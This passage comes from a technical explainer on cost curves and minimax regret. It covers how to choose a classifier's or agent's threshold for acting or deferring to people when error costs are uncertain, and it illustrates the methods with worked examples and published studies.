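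The cautious setting from the ROC example becomes a line from 0.10 to 0.50, the middle setting a line from 0.30 to 0.35, and the liberal setting a line from 0.50 to 0.10. The cautious and liberal lines cross at q = 0.5, at a height of 0.30. The middle line is at 0.325 there, the closest it comes to being the lowest. The ROC graph already showed that the middle setting is never the best choice, but the cost curve also shows that using it adds at least 2.5% of the maximum possible cost compared with the better of the other two settings.

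The lowest line at each q forms the lower envelope, which is the best cost attainable with the available classifiers. Each corner of the ROC convex hull becomes a straight segment of the envelope, and each edge becomes a kink where two segments meet. A range of costs becomes an interval on the horizontal axis. In Provost and Fawcett's dollar example, where the slopes run from 1/5 to 1/2, q lies between 0.67 and 0.83.

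### What the plot makes visible

Drummond and Holte compare two classifiers on a set of Japanese credit applications, 44.5% of which are positive (approved by the lender). One is 1R, which uses a single feature of the application, and the other is a decision tree built by the program C4.5. The two classifiers' lines cross at q = 0.445. C4.5 has the lower expected cost below that value, and 1R has the lower expected cost above it.

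The crossing is at the share of positives in the data, so the two classifiers have the same error rate on this data set. Their expected costs are equal only if both kinds of error cost the same. With these class frequencies, 1R has the lower expected cost if wrongly refusing an application costs more than wrongly approving one, and C4.5 does if it costs less. The class frequencies may also be wrong. In a similar German data set, 70% of the applications are positive, and Drummond and Holte note that perhaps neither figure reflects reality. At 70% and equal error costs, 1R would be the better choice, provided its error rates within each class stayed the same.

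The plot also shows when a classifier is worth using. Never raising the alarm gives a line that rises from 0 to 1, and always raising it gives a line that falls from 1 to 0. A classifier is useful only where its line lies below both. Together, the cautious and liberal settings cover q between 1/6 and 5/6. If negatives are five times as common as positives and both errors cost the same, q is 1/6, so the cautious setting does no better than never raising the alarm.

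This range is hard to read from an ROC graph because people judge slopes poorly by eye. In one of Drummond and Holte's examples, a rough reading of the ROC graph gives a useful range of 0.05 to 0.94, while the cost curve gives 0.14 to 0.85. They also approximately reproduced part of a published experiment that tested decision trees at error-cost ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. At 5:1 and 10:1, giving every case the same label would have had a lower cost than using any of the trees.

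The vertical distance between two cost curves is their difference in cost, so a reader can see whether one classifier is better by enough to matter. Averaging several cost curves at each q gives the average cost, which the usual ways of averaging ROC curves do not. The plot can also show confidence bands, and the area under a curve is the average cost over all values of q.

In *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves*, Holte and Drummond describe a case where a rough estimate of the costs was enough. Frattini and colleagues (2010) compared models that predict which land is prone to landslides. Error costs and landslide frequencies are hard to determine for any one area and differ greatly between areas. But the cost curve showed that one model had the lowest expected cost for all q below 0.8 and another for all q above it, so a planner only needs to judge whether an area's q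 is above or below 0.8.

The envelope has to be built from measured error rates. Drummond and Holte tested a naive Bayes classifier whose threshold was set from the costs alone, as if its scores were true probabilities. On a sonar dataset, this threshold was close to the best choice only near q = 0.45. Below 0.2 and above 0.7, it did considerably worse than giving every case the same label. But the envelope is slightly too optimistic because the same data are used to choose the settings and to estimate their costs, and an unbiased estimate needs fresh data.

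Dividing by the maximum cost also removes information about how large the costs are. Error costs of 2 and 1 give the same plot as 20 and 10, so readers cannot convert the height of a line into euros unless they know the size of the costs.

### The curve for ten thousand tasks

For an agent that either acts or defers, the cost ratio R can serve as the horizontal axis. With one deferral as the unit of cost, each operating point in the 10,000-task example is a line that starts at its number of deferrals and rises by its expected number of errors for each unit of R:

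| Agent acts on | Total cost | Cheapest when R is | Cost at R = 10 | Cost at R = 100 | Cost at R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10,000 | above 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A | 4,000 + 3R | 200 to 2,000 | 4,030 | 4,300 | 7,000 |
| A, B | 2,000 + 13R | 33.3 to 200 | 2,130 | 3,300 | 15,000 |
| A, B, C | 500 + 58R | 5 to 33.3 | 1,080 | 6,300 | 58,500 |
| everything | 158R | below 5 | 1,580 | 15,800 | 158,000 |

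Neighbouring lines cross at the switching points found earlier. For example, the lines 2,000 + 13R and 4,000 + 3R cross at R = 200, where both equal 4,600.

Deferring lowers the total cost wherever the lower envelope lies below the line for acting on everything, which is true for every R above 5. The vertical gap between them shows how much the option to defer saves, which is the cost of 500 deferrals at R = 10 and 12,500 at R = 100. The flat line at 10,000 shows the cost for a company that has no agent. Adding the agent saves that company the cost of 6,700 deferrals at R = 100 and 3,000 at R = 1,000, but nothing once R exceeds 2,000.

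The envelope flattens as R grows because its slope is the expected number of errors, which falls from 158 to 58, 13, 3 and finally 0. When R rises from 10 to 1,000, the lowest attainable cost rises only from 1,080 to 7,000, because a manager who knows R hands more tasks to people as R rises. If the manager keeps the agent on groups A, B and C throughout, the cost rises from 1,080 to 58,500.

The choice hardly matters close to a switching point. If R is either 180 or 220, the loss from a wrong choice between A alone and A with B is 200 deferrals out of roughly 4,500. The choice matters most when the range of R extends far beyond a switching point.

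Drummond and Holte's normalised axis is less convenient here because its counterpart, R/(R + 1), would squeeze the range from R = 10 to R = 1,000 between 0.909 and 0.999. A logarithmic axis for R spreads that range out. The lines then bend, but they still cross at the same values of R.

### Planes for classifiers that can defer

A two-class classifier that can defer has three costs and therefore two ratios. Friedel divides everything by the cost of a miss, which leaves the relative cost of a false alarm, μ = a/b, and the relative cost of a deferral, ν = d/b. An abstention window is a pair of thresholds between which the classifier abstains. If a window produces M misses, F false alarms and D deferrals on n validation cases, its cost per case is

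(M + Fμ + Dν)/n.

With μ and ν on the horizontal axes and cost as the height, each window is a plane. The clinic's thresholds of 0.10 and 0.90 give the plane 1 + μ + 46ν, before dividing by 76, and thresholds of 0.10 and 0.70 give 1 + 5μ + 36ν. The two planes meet where ν = 0.4μ, or d = 0.4a. If a false alarm costs 10, the switching point is again a fee of 4. If the cost of a false alarm is uncertain, the switching point is too, and it would rise to a fee of 6 if a false alarm cost 15.

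The lowest planes together form a faceted surface, the counterpart of the lower envelope. Deferring lowers the cost wherever the lowest plane belongs to a window that defers some cases. Friedel also projects this surface onto a flat map and colours each point by its cost or by the share of cases the best window defers. The second map makes it easy to see where deferring lowers the cost.

Much of the map can be ruled out before considering a particular classifier. If "positive" is the class that costs more to misclassify, μ is at most 1. The limit on deferral costs derived earlier is then ν ≤ μ/(1 + μ), which is at most one half. The area below this limit covers 31% of the square in which both ratios run from 0 to 1. For a particular classifier, the area where deferring pays is usually smaller.

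### Two kinds of surface

The surface over μ and ν assumes fixed class frequencies. Friedel also describes a surface for cases where the frequencies are uncertain as well. It follows Drummond and Holte more closely and uses the axes

πb / (πb + (1 − π)a + d) and (1 − π)a / (πb + (1 − π)a + d).

Deferral's share is 1 minus the sum of these two shares, so the cost of deferring is low where they add up to nearly 1 and high where both are small.

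This version covers more situations but is harder to read, because changing one quantity can move the point along both axes. Suppose a miss costs 6, a false alarm 4 and a deferral 2. If the classes are equally common, the point is (0.43, 0.29). If the share of positives falls to 40%, the point moves to (0.35, 0.35), even though the costs are the same. In the plot over μ and ν, raising the cost of a false alarm moves the point only to the right, and raising the cost of a deferral moves it only upwards.

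The version with variable frequencies also assumes that the share of deferred cases doesn't depend on how common positives are, which is only roughly true. With thresholds of 0.10 and 0.90, the diabetes network defers 69% of the diabetic patients and 56% of the healthy ones, so it would defer a larger share of patients in a clinic where diabetes is more common.

Under that assumption, the simpler surface also works for other class frequencies. Friedel gives the example of a surface computed for 50% positives when the true share is 80%, with μ = 0.8 and ν = 0.4. The positives now weigh 1.6 times as much and the negatives 0.4 times as much, so the reader looks up the point μ = 0.2, ν = 0.25 and multiplies the height there by 1.6. Finding the best window doesn't require the multiplication.

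Friedel presented the curves again in a 2006 workshop paper, which is listed in the University of Alberta's *Papers Describing Cost Curves*. *Performance visualization spaces for classification with rejection option* (Hanczar, 2019) compares three other ways to plot classifiers that can abstain, including one that shows a classifier as a line, and discusses the advantages and drawbacks of each.

### Computing the surface

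A program could draw the surface by trying every window at every pair of cost ratios. But 1,000 distinct scores allow about 500,000 windows, so a grid of 100 by 100 cost pairs would take about five billion evaluations. Friedel's faster method needs at most about ten million, because the work at each grid point grows in proportion to the number of scores and not to its square. It has four steps:

1. Sort the validation cases by score and merge neighbouring cases of the same class, since no optimal threshold falls between them.
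2. For each μ, find the best single threshold without deferral. As false alarms become more expensive, this threshold never moves down, so each search can start where the last one ended.
3. Starting from that threshold, move the lower end of the window down and the upper end up, and choose the best position for each end separately.
4. As ν rises, search only inside the previous window, because the best window can only shrink.

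The third step works because, whenever deferral costs little enough to be worthwhile, some optimal window includes the best single threshold. Suppose the window lay entirely above the threshold. The cases between the two would be labelled negative. Because the threshold is the best one, labelling these cases positive would cost no more, so the share of them that are positive is at least a/(a + b). Labelling them negative therefore costs at least ab/(a + b) per case, and deferring them costs no more than that. Extending the window down to the threshold therefore never raises the cost. The same argument applies to a window entirely below the threshold.

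### Gene sequences and toxic chemicals

Friedel tested abstention on three data sets. The first has 3,217 gene sequences, each to be classified as coming from barley or from a fungus that infects it. The other two contain chemical compounds, and the task is to predict whether each causes mutations (684 compounds) or cancer in rodents (408 compounds). Friedel trained five learning methods on each data set. Both kinds of error had the same cost. A deferral cost a fifth of an error for the gene sequences and the mutation data (R = 5) and two fifths for the cancer data (R = 2.5), where almost every case would have been deferred at a lower cost. Friedel tested the abstention windows on data that had not been used to choose them.

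The table shows two methods for each data set. The costs in the last two columns are calculated from Friedel's accuracies and deferral rates, with one error as the unit.

| Data and method | Accuracy without deferral | Accuracy when acting | Deferred | Cost without deferral | Cost with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes, support vector machine | 92.9% | 96.3% | 11.3% | 0.071 | 0.055 |
| Genes, naive Bayes | 87.1% | 93.5% | 24.3% | 0.129 | 0.098 |
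| Mutations, random forest | 72.8% | 84.1% | 53.2% | 0.272 | 0.181 |
| Mutations, decision tree | 76.8% | 82.8% | 60.8% | 0.232 | 0.189 |
| Cancer, support vector machine | 56.9% | 62.3% | 56.4% | 0.431 | 0.390 |
| Cancer, naive Bayes | 55.1% | 57.6% | 62.9% | 0.449 | 0.409 |

Deferral lowered the cost for all five methods on all three data sets, but some methods still did no better than deferring every case, which costs 0.20 per case on the gene sequences and the mutation data and 0.40 on the cancer data. On the gene sequences, every method cost well below 0.20. On the mutation data, the methods cost between 0.180 and 0.201, so using a classifier saved at most a tenth of the cost of sending every compound to the laboratory. On the cancer data, only two methods cost less than 0.40, and the better one saved 0.01, so most of the benefit of deferral there came from not relying on the classifier.

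The mutation data also show that the best classifier can depend on whether it is allowed to defer. The decision tree is more accurate than the random forest when both must label every compound. On Friedel's surface, the tree has the lowest cost when μ is above 0.6 and ν is above 0.4, where deferring costs too much to be useful. The random forest has a lower cost where deferral costs little enough to use, and also where a false alarm costs less than 0.4 times as much as a miss. A team that picks the most accurate classifier and then adds a reject rule may therefore pick the wrong one. This evidence is weak because Friedel thinks the differences between the classifiers are probably not statistically significant. Naive Bayes had a higher cost than the random forest everywhere on the surface, but a slightly lower one in the separate test at R = 5 (0.180 against 0.181).

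The size of the validation set limits which cost ratios a cost curve can distinguish. On the gene sequences, when Friedel lowered the deferral cost to a thousandth of the cost of an error, the support vector machine deferred 70% of the sequences and was right on 99.9% of the rest. Lowering the deferral cost further, even to 10⁻²⁰ of an error, changed nothing, probably because the chosen window already left no errors on the validation data. Once deferring all validation cases costs less than a single error, the best window is the one that defers the fewest cases without making any errors, and no lower deferral cost can change it. With about 3,000 validation cases, the curve therefore cannot distinguish between cost ratios far above 3,000. Friedel's explanation is that deferral was still more expensive than the few remaining errors, but that can't be right at 10⁻²⁰, where deferring every sequence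 would cost far less than one error.

### More ratios than a plot can hold

The surface becomes impossible to draw with a third uncertain ratio, which arises if deferring a positive costs a different amount from deferring a negative. Friedel gives an example from the gene data. Public databases contain far more plant genes than fungal genes, so people who look up deferred sequences there are more likely to find a match for a barley gene than for a fungal one. Deferring a fungal sequence therefore costs more.

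The number of cost ratios grows quickly with the number of classes. Three classes have six kinds of error, which together with one deferral cost leave six ratios, and ten classes leave 90. Each setting's cost is still linear in the unknown costs, and a program can still find the lowest-cost setting for any given values. Drummond and Holte suggest drawing a separate plot for each class against all the others, but such a plot can't distinguish confusing two similar diseases from confusing a mild disease with a deadly one.

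When costs vary from case to case, the plot still works if the variation is unrelated to the classifier's errors. A doctor who knows that a false alarm would be unusually harmful for one patient can read the plot at a different point for that patient. But if the classifier is more or less likely to make errors on high-cost cases than on low-cost ones, counting errors is not enough. Two agents that each pay 13 invoices wrongly have the same line on the plot, even if one makes its mistakes on invoices for €50 and the other on invoices for €50,000.

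The plot may not even include the best policy. Suppose that in the 10,000-task example a wrong action in group A costs 100 times as much as one in any other group, and let R be the cost ratio for those other groups. Acting on group A still avoids 6,000 deferrals, but its three expected errors now cost as much as 300 ordinary ones, so acting is worthwhile only if R is below 20. Acting on group B is worthwhile up to R = 200, as before. At R = 100, the agent should therefore act on B and defer A to people, even though its actions in A are a tenth as likely to be wrong. No threshold on error probability produces that policy, so it has no line on the cost curve. To find it, the agent has to compare the expected loss from acting on each task with the cost of deferring.

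## How does minimax regret pick one threshold from a range of costs?

A cost curve gives the lowest-cost setting for each value of R, but a manager who knows only that R lies between 10 and 1,000 must choose one setting for the whole range. The manager could assign a probability to each value and minimise the expected cost. Two other methods need only the range. Minimax cost picks the setting whose highest cost in the range is lowest. Minimax regret uses each setting's regret, which is its cost at a given R minus the cost of the best available setting at that R, and picks the setting whose largest regret in the range is smallest.

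### Planning for the highest cost

No setting's cost falls as R rises, so each setting costs most at the top of the range. Minimax cost therefore picks the setting that would be best if R were known to be 1,000. In the 10,000-task example, that setting is acting on group A alone. The lower end of the range has no influence, so a manager who knew that R lay between 990 and 1,000 would make the same choice.

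For a two-class classifier the worst case is less obvious, because expensive false alarms and expensive misses call for moving the threshold in opposite directions. If costs and class frequencies are completely unknown, q on the cost curve can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a setting's highest normalised cost is the larger of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate. Sanchez, in *Optimal threshold estimation for binary classifiers using game theory*, treats this as a game between the classifier and nature. The best threshold makes the two rates equal. For the diabetes network the closest setting is 0.25, with a false-alarm rate of 24% and a miss rate of 27%.

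Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott compared two ways to minimise the larger of a classifier's two error rates in *Minimax Support Vector Machines*, using 11 benchmark data sets. The first is to train the classifier as usual and then move its threshold. The second is to weight the two classes separately during training and search for the weights that minimise the larger error rate. Weighting worked better overall. On the "splice" data, the larger error rate was 11.4% with weighting and 15.7% with a moved threshold, although moving the threshold was slightly better on a diabetes data set (28.9% against 30.2%). A developer who knows before training that the costs will stay unknown can therefore often do better by weighting the classes than by adjusting a finished classifier.

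Sometimes the uncertainty is a list of possible cost tables, such as one from each of several experts. In *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, Wang and Tang (2012) look for the classifier with the lowest worst-case total cost over such a list. They first delete every table in which both error costs are no higher than in some other table. They then prove that the solution is either the lowest-cost classifier for one remaining table or the minimax classifier for one pair of remaining tables. Along the ROC convex hull, the cost under any single table falls to a minimum and then rises. The upper edge of all these curves therefore has its lowest point either at the bottom of one curve or where a falling curve crosses a rising one. For 20 tables, this means solving 20 single-table problems and 190 paired ones.

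Wang and Tang tested the paired method on ten UCI data sets with lists of 3, 5, 10 and 20 randomly generated tables. They compared it with a method that considers only the lowest-cost classifier for each table and one that trains on all the tables at once. On test data, the paired method had the lowest worst-case cost in all 40 combinations of data set and list length, counting two ties. With 20 tables on the mushroom data, its worst-case cost was about 2,040, against 4,270 for the single-table method and 6,114 for training on all the tables at once. The comparison with the single-table method favors the paired method, which examines the same candidates and more. Training on all the tables at once should in principle do equally well, and Wang and Tang attributed its poor results to their simple learning algorithm.

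For the agent, the deletion step alone would settle which table to use. If a deferral always costs 1, the table with R = 1,000 has error costs at least as high as those in every other table in the range, so it is the only one left. Several tables remain only if those with higher error costs have lower deferral costs.

### Measuring the loss in hindsight

Minimax regret goes back to a 1951 paper by L. J. Savage. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains its appeal with a disaster scenario in which every option does badly. Minimax cost picks the option that is least bad in the disaster, even if it is only slightly better there and much worse everywhere else. Regret subtracts the cost that no choice could have avoided.

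They also compared the two methods in a simulation with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing all six costs at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 with minimax cost and 0.329 with minimax regret, which is about 4% lower. The simulation was not designed to favour either method.

In the 10,000-task example, subtracting the lowest attainable cost at each R from each setting's cost gives these regrets, in units of one deferral:

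| Agent acts on | Regret at R = 10 | Regret at R = 100 | Regret at R = 1,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8,920 | 6,700 | 3,000 | 8,920 |
| A | 2,950 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,950 |
| A, B | 1,050 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 3,000 | 51,500 | 51,500 |
| everything | 500 | 12,500 | 151,000 | 151,000 |

Minimax regret picks group A alone, with a largest regret of 2,950. The seemingly safe choice of deferring everything has three times that regret, because at R = 10 people would do thousands of tasks that the agent could have done at little risk. A different setting would win if the costs were in units of one error.

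Minimax cost also picks group A here, but the two methods can disagree. If R lies between 10 and 400, minimax cost still picks A, which costs 5,200 at R = 400, versus 7,200 for A and B together. Minimax regret picks A and B, whose largest regret is 2,000, at R = 400. The largest regret for A alone is still 2,950, at R = 10.

Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* that regret is also worth using because a rule with a small maximum regret is close to the best possible one, whatever the truth is. How close depends on the case. At R = 10, a regret of 2,950 makes the manager's cost almost four times the lowest attainable cost.

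### Why the ends of the range are enough

The table needs only its first and third regret columns, because a setting's largest regret always occurs at one end of the range. The proof has three steps.

1. Each setting's cost is a straight line in R, as on the cost curve.
2. The lowest attainable cost is the minimum of several such lines, so it is concave, meaning that it never falls below the straight line joining two of its points. To see this, take any R between two others. Whichever setting is best there has a cost that lies on a straight line, and at both ends of the interval this cost is at least the lowest attainable one.
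3. Regret is a straight line minus a concave curve, so it is convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. Its value inside the range therefore can't exceed the larger of its values at the two ends.

The clinic from the diabetes example can use this result to choose between upper thresholds of 0.90 and 0.70 when the referral fee lies between 3 and 4.5. The largest regret for 0.90 is 5, at the highest fee, and the largest for 0.70 is 10, at the lowest fee, so minimax regret picks 0.90.

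The proof also works for several uncertain costs, because a setting's total cost is linear in all of them. The largest regret then occurs at a corner of the cost region. Suppose that the referral fee lies between 3 and 4.5, a false alarm costs between 8 and 12, and a miss costs 50. Across the four corners, the largest regret for the threshold 0.90 is 17, when the fee is 4.5 and a false alarm costs 8. The largest regret for 0.70 is 18, when the fee is 3 and a false alarm costs 12. Minimax regret therefore still selects 0.90, by a margin of 1.

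The minimum of several linear functions is concave however many costs vary. Wang and Tang doubt that the concavity carries over from class frequencies to costs, because two frequencies add up to 1 while two costs need not have a fixed sum, but the proof doesn't depend on the sum.

With many costs, there are too many corners to check. Ten classes have 90 error costs and one deferral cost, so giving each its own range produces 2⁹¹ corners. Comparing settings in pairs avoids checking them all. One setting's total cost exceeds another's by the most when every cost it incurs more often is at its upper limit and every cost it incurs less often is at its lower limit. A setting's largest regret is the largest of these differences across all its rivals. Five settings need only 20 such comparisons.

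Relying only on the two ends of the range is also a weakness of minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary describe how Great Britain's electricity grid operator uses the method to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for a coming winter. In its 2015 report, the operator weighed the price of new capacity (£49,000 per megawatt) against the harm from power cuts (£17,000 per megawatt-hour) in 19 scenarios, and the method gave 47.8 gigawatts. The two most extreme scenarios alone give the same figure. The other 17 could change without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. A manager who sets a threshold this way should likewise take the most care over the two ends of the range, because the method doesn't use any knowledge about the values between them.

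### A single task

For one task with error probability e, the method gives a simple threshold. If the agent acts, its largest regret is eR − 1 at the top of the range. If it defers, its largest regret is 1 − eR at the bottom. Acting has the smaller maximum when

e < 2 / (lowest R + highest R),

so the agent should act as if R were the midpoint of the range. For a range from 10 to 1,000 the midpoint is 505, and the break-even error rate is about 0.2%. Group A's error probability is below this and all the others are above it, which gives the same decision as the table.

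The two calculations can disagree because a single R applies to every task in the batch. Some tasks would have their largest regret at R = 10 and others at R = 1,000, so the largest regret for the batch is not the sum of the largest regrets for the individual tasks. Dominitz and Manski encounter a similar difficulty in medicine, where the maximum regret of a treatment policy for a varied population can't be found by maximizing regret separately for each type of patient.

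### Mixing two settings

The manager can get below 2,950 by letting the agent handle some of group B. Suppose it acts on all of group A and on each task in group B with probability w. Its regret at R = 10 is then 2,950 − 1,900w, because handling all of group B would save 1,900. At R = 1,000 its regret is 8,000w. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

w = 2,950 / 9,900 ≈ 0.30.

On average, the agent handles about 596 of the 2,000 tasks in group B, which gives about 3,404 deferrals and 6 expected errors. The regret is about 2,384 at both ends of the range, 19% less than for group A alone. No other mixture of the five settings has a lower maximum regret.

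This mixture is optimal when R is 200, the switching point at which acting on A alone costs the same as acting on both A and B. A manager who knew that R was 200 could act on any share of group B at the same cost, but would have no reason to split the group at any other known value of R. The 30% share comes only from balancing regret at the two ends of the range. It would also be optimal for someone who gave R = 1,000 a probability of about 19% and R = 10 a probability of about 81%, since the expected value of R is then 200.

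### Is random deferral acceptable?

Treating identical tasks differently may not matter for invoices, but it is hard to defend to two people with identical insurance claims if a human reviewer reads only one of the claims. Someone may also be able to resubmit a deferred request until the agent acts on it. The company can prevent this by fixing the random draw for each task, so that the same request always gets the same answer.

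The draw should also be separate for each task. A single draw for the whole batch gives the same expected regret, but the agent would then handle either group A alone or both groups, and handling both means a regret of 8,000 if R = 1,000. With separate draws, the number of group B tasks the agent handles will usually be within about 40 of the expected 596. People also see a random sample of group B, which the company can use to check whether the agent's error probability is 0.5%.

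Finer scores usually make randomness unnecessary. Group B needs a random split only because the agent gives all 2,000 tasks the same error probability. If it could tell the safer tasks from the riskier ones, it could act on the safest 30% and make fewer errors than with a random 30%. *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) gives an example in which choosing at random between two thresholds has a lower maximum regret than any single threshold, but such cases hardly arose in its simulations. The paper suggests that a need for randomness may be a sign that the classifier is too simple for the data.

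A fixed threshold is therefore the better choice for most deployments. In the example, the mixture saves at most 566 deferrals, and a company may reasonably give up that saving for a rule it can explain.

### Unknown class frequencies

Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues developed their method for classifiers that face unknown class frequencies. They leave out unknown costs because, they argue, users usually know the costs and can adjust the decision rule themselves. A fixed classifier's expected cost is linear in the class frequencies, and the curve of lowest attainable costs is concave in the usual terminology (the paper calls it convex), so the classifier's largest regret occurs where every case belongs to the same class. The best classifier there always names that class, so the regret is the fixed classifier's average cost on that class minus the cost of a correct answer.

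Their algorithm trains a neural network with a weight for each class, measures the regret on each class, moves weight towards the classes with above-average regret, and continues training. It aims to make the regrets equal. They tested it on eight data sets, five of which appear here with the largest regret over all possible class frequencies:

| Data set | Ordinary training | Equal class weights | Minimax cost | Minimax regret |
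|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance customers | 2.78 | 0.99 | 16.32 | 0.92 |
| Page blocks | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Dermatology | 1.03 | 1.28 | 7.62 | 0.78 |
| German credit | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The two minimax methods can differ widely, as they do on the insurance data. Correctly identifying a buyer earns 17, mistaking a non-buyer for a buyer costs 1, and ignoring anyone costs nothing. The worst case for cost is a population with no buyers, so the minimax-cost classifier ignores almost everybody. It loses at most 0.02 per customer, while the minimax-regret classifier can lose up to 0.86. But if everybody were a buyer, the minimax-cost classifier would forgo 16.32 of the 17 it could have earned on each customer. On the handwritten digits, the two methods give the same result because a correct answer has the same cost for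 every class.

A population made up entirely of insurance buyers is unrealistic, and training a classifier for a realistic range of frequencies gives much better results within that range. When Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues assumed that between 3% and 85% of customers were buyers, the largest regret within that range was 0.17 for a classifier trained for it and 0.77 for the one trained for all possible frequencies. On a set of Australian credit data, preparing for unrealistic frequencies made the classifier much worse than ordinary training did. Its regret within the realistic range reached 0.64, while the regret from ordinary training never exceeded 0.03.

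Building worst-case regret into training does not always help. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, considers a model whose users apply different thresholds, which could follow any of several distributions. He derives the training loss with the best guarantee on worst-case regret within a fixed budget. In a calculation with three distributions, the factor in the guarantee was 30% lower than for the Brier loss, a standard measure based on squared error. In simulations, however, the new loss did not reliably lower the regret itself. Ordinary log loss had the lowest average worst-case regret when the model could fit the data well. When it could not, the new loss and the Brier loss had nearly the same regret.

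### Minimax methods with abstention

Neither Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues nor Wang and Tang allow the classifier to abstain. Horowitz and Lee (2025), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, combine minimax regret with abstention, but they take the costs as known. The uncertainty is about the right label for a kind of case that is missing from the data. Their model confines the case's score to an interval, and the right label is positive if the true score is above zero. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the classifier gives the matching label. If the interval contains zero, it abstains, as long as the largest regret from abstaining is no greater than the regret from either mistake.

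If abstaining is impossible, the minimax regret classifier picks a label at random. The probability of the positive label is the regret from a false negative divided by the sum of the regrets from a false negative and a false positive. If an employer would regret missing a good applicant three times as much as interviewing an unsuitable one, they would invite a doubtful applicant with a probability of 75%.

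Abstaining can be a safe middle course when the label is uncertain but the costs are known. It is no longer safe when R itself is uncertain, because abstaining is the better choice only if R is high.

Current theory on abstention also tends to assume known costs. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, works out how many examples a learner needs when it is told the penalty for wrong answers, as in the confidence-threshold tests for language models. His analysis is also minimax, but it takes the worst case over what the learner might have to learn. He shows that abstaining brings no benefit at confidence thresholds up to 50%. Above that, the benefit depends on the kind of pattern being learned, and for some patterns it grows in proportion to R.

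### Options that nobody chooses

Regret compares a setting with the best alternative, so the choice can depend on which alternatives are available. Suppose that R lies between 10 and 400 and the manager can choose only between acting on A and acting on A and B. The largest regret is 1,900 for A and 2,000 for A and B, so minimax regret picks A. If the manager can also act on A, B and C, that option has a largest regret of 18,500, so it is not picked. But it reduces the lowest attainable cost at R = 10 from 2,130 to 1,080, which raises the largest regret for A to 2,950. The largest regret for A and B is still 2,000, so minimax regret now picks A and B.

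This looks irrational, like a diner switching from fish to chicken after learning that beef is also available. Mixing makes the jump smaller, but the best share of group B for the agent to handle still rises from 49% to 76% when the third option is added.

Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is the single cheapest in some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a new option with suitable costs. In their example with three projects, X, Y and Z, the planner builds only Y if Z is on the list, but builds both X and Y if Z is left off. The company behind X therefore has an interest in keeping Z out, even though Z would not win. Similarly, a vendor who wants its agent to handle more tasks could add a reckless setting to the list to make a moderately permissive one look better.

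Defenders of minimax regret reply that such an option is not irrelevant. In the example, the regret for A at R = 10 has two parts, 1,900 from deferring group B unnecessarily and 1,050 from deferring group C unnecessarily. The second part counts only when the third option is available, because otherwise the agent can't take on group C. When it is available, a manager who chooses A would make both mistakes at the same value of R. A manager who chooses A and B would be too cautious about group C if R is low and too bold about group B if R is high, but can't make both mistakes at once. The third option therefore gives the manager a reason to hedge by choosing A and B.

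Defenders can also cite Jörg Stoye (2011), who, Anderson and Zachary report, derived minimax regret from eight axioms, including a weaker form of independence. Under that form, a new option can't change the choice between the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option is at least as good. Anderson and Zachary also prove that any regret-based method that satisfies full independence, responds continuously to regrets and never rewards larger ones amounts to minimising the expected cost under some set of probabilities. A manager who turned to minimax regret for lack of such probabilities would therefore need them to get full independence.

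The list of options for an agent's threshold needn't be arbitrary, because the manager can include every setting that the agent supports and that the company would be willing to use if it knew R. Since the largest regret always occurs at an end of the range, only the settings with the lowest cost at each end affect the largest regret of any other setting. For a range from 10 to 400, these are acting on A, B and C and acting on A alone. The dispute is then about whether the company would let the agent handle group C if it knew that R was 10. If the law requires a person to handle those tasks, acting on all three groups does not belong on the list, and the agent should act only on group A. Otherwise, the agent should handle group B as well.

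## What happens to the threshold as the cost range widens?

Minimax regret returns a single threshold for a range of R as narrow as 10 to 12 or as wide as 1 to 10,000. The error probabilities almost determine that threshold when the range is narrow, but much of it depends on the choice of method when the range is wide. How much depends on the number of tasks that should be answered at some values of R in the range and deferred at others.

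### Contested cases

Let L be the lowest possible value of R and H the highest. If a task's error probability is below 1/H, acting is cheaper at every R in the range. If it is above 1/L, deferring is always cheaper. Tasks in between are contested, meaning that the cheaper choice depends on R. In the 10,000-task example, a group is contested when its switching point (2,000 for A, 200 for B, 33 for C and 5 for D) is between L and H.

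| Range of R | Always act | Always defer | Contested | Contested share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | A, B, C | D | none | 0% |
| 10 to 100 | A, B | D | C | 15% |
| 10 to 1,000 | A | D | B, C | 35% |
| 1 to 10,000 | none | none | all | 100% |

The share of contested tasks also depends on where the error probabilities lie. A range from 40 to 190 leaves no tasks contested, while the much narrower range from 30 to 40 leaves 1,500 contested. To settle all 2,000 tasks in group B, a manager needs to know only whether R is above or below 200.

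A manager can always shrink the contested share by assuming a narrower range, but must then defend that assumption. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes this trade-off in policy research. Weak assumptions can win wide agreement but usually yield only bounds, while strong ones yield exact answers that people may dispute. He calls the temptation to assume too much "the lure of incredible certitude". An example is choosing a single figure for R because the formula needs one.

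### Rules that return more than one option

Some decision rules return every option that could be right. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several of them for cases where the probabilities are known only within limits. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected gain under at least one set of possible probabilities. It is maximal if no single rival has a higher expected gain under all of them. A weaker test, interval dominance, discards an option only if its highest expected gain is below some rival's lowest.

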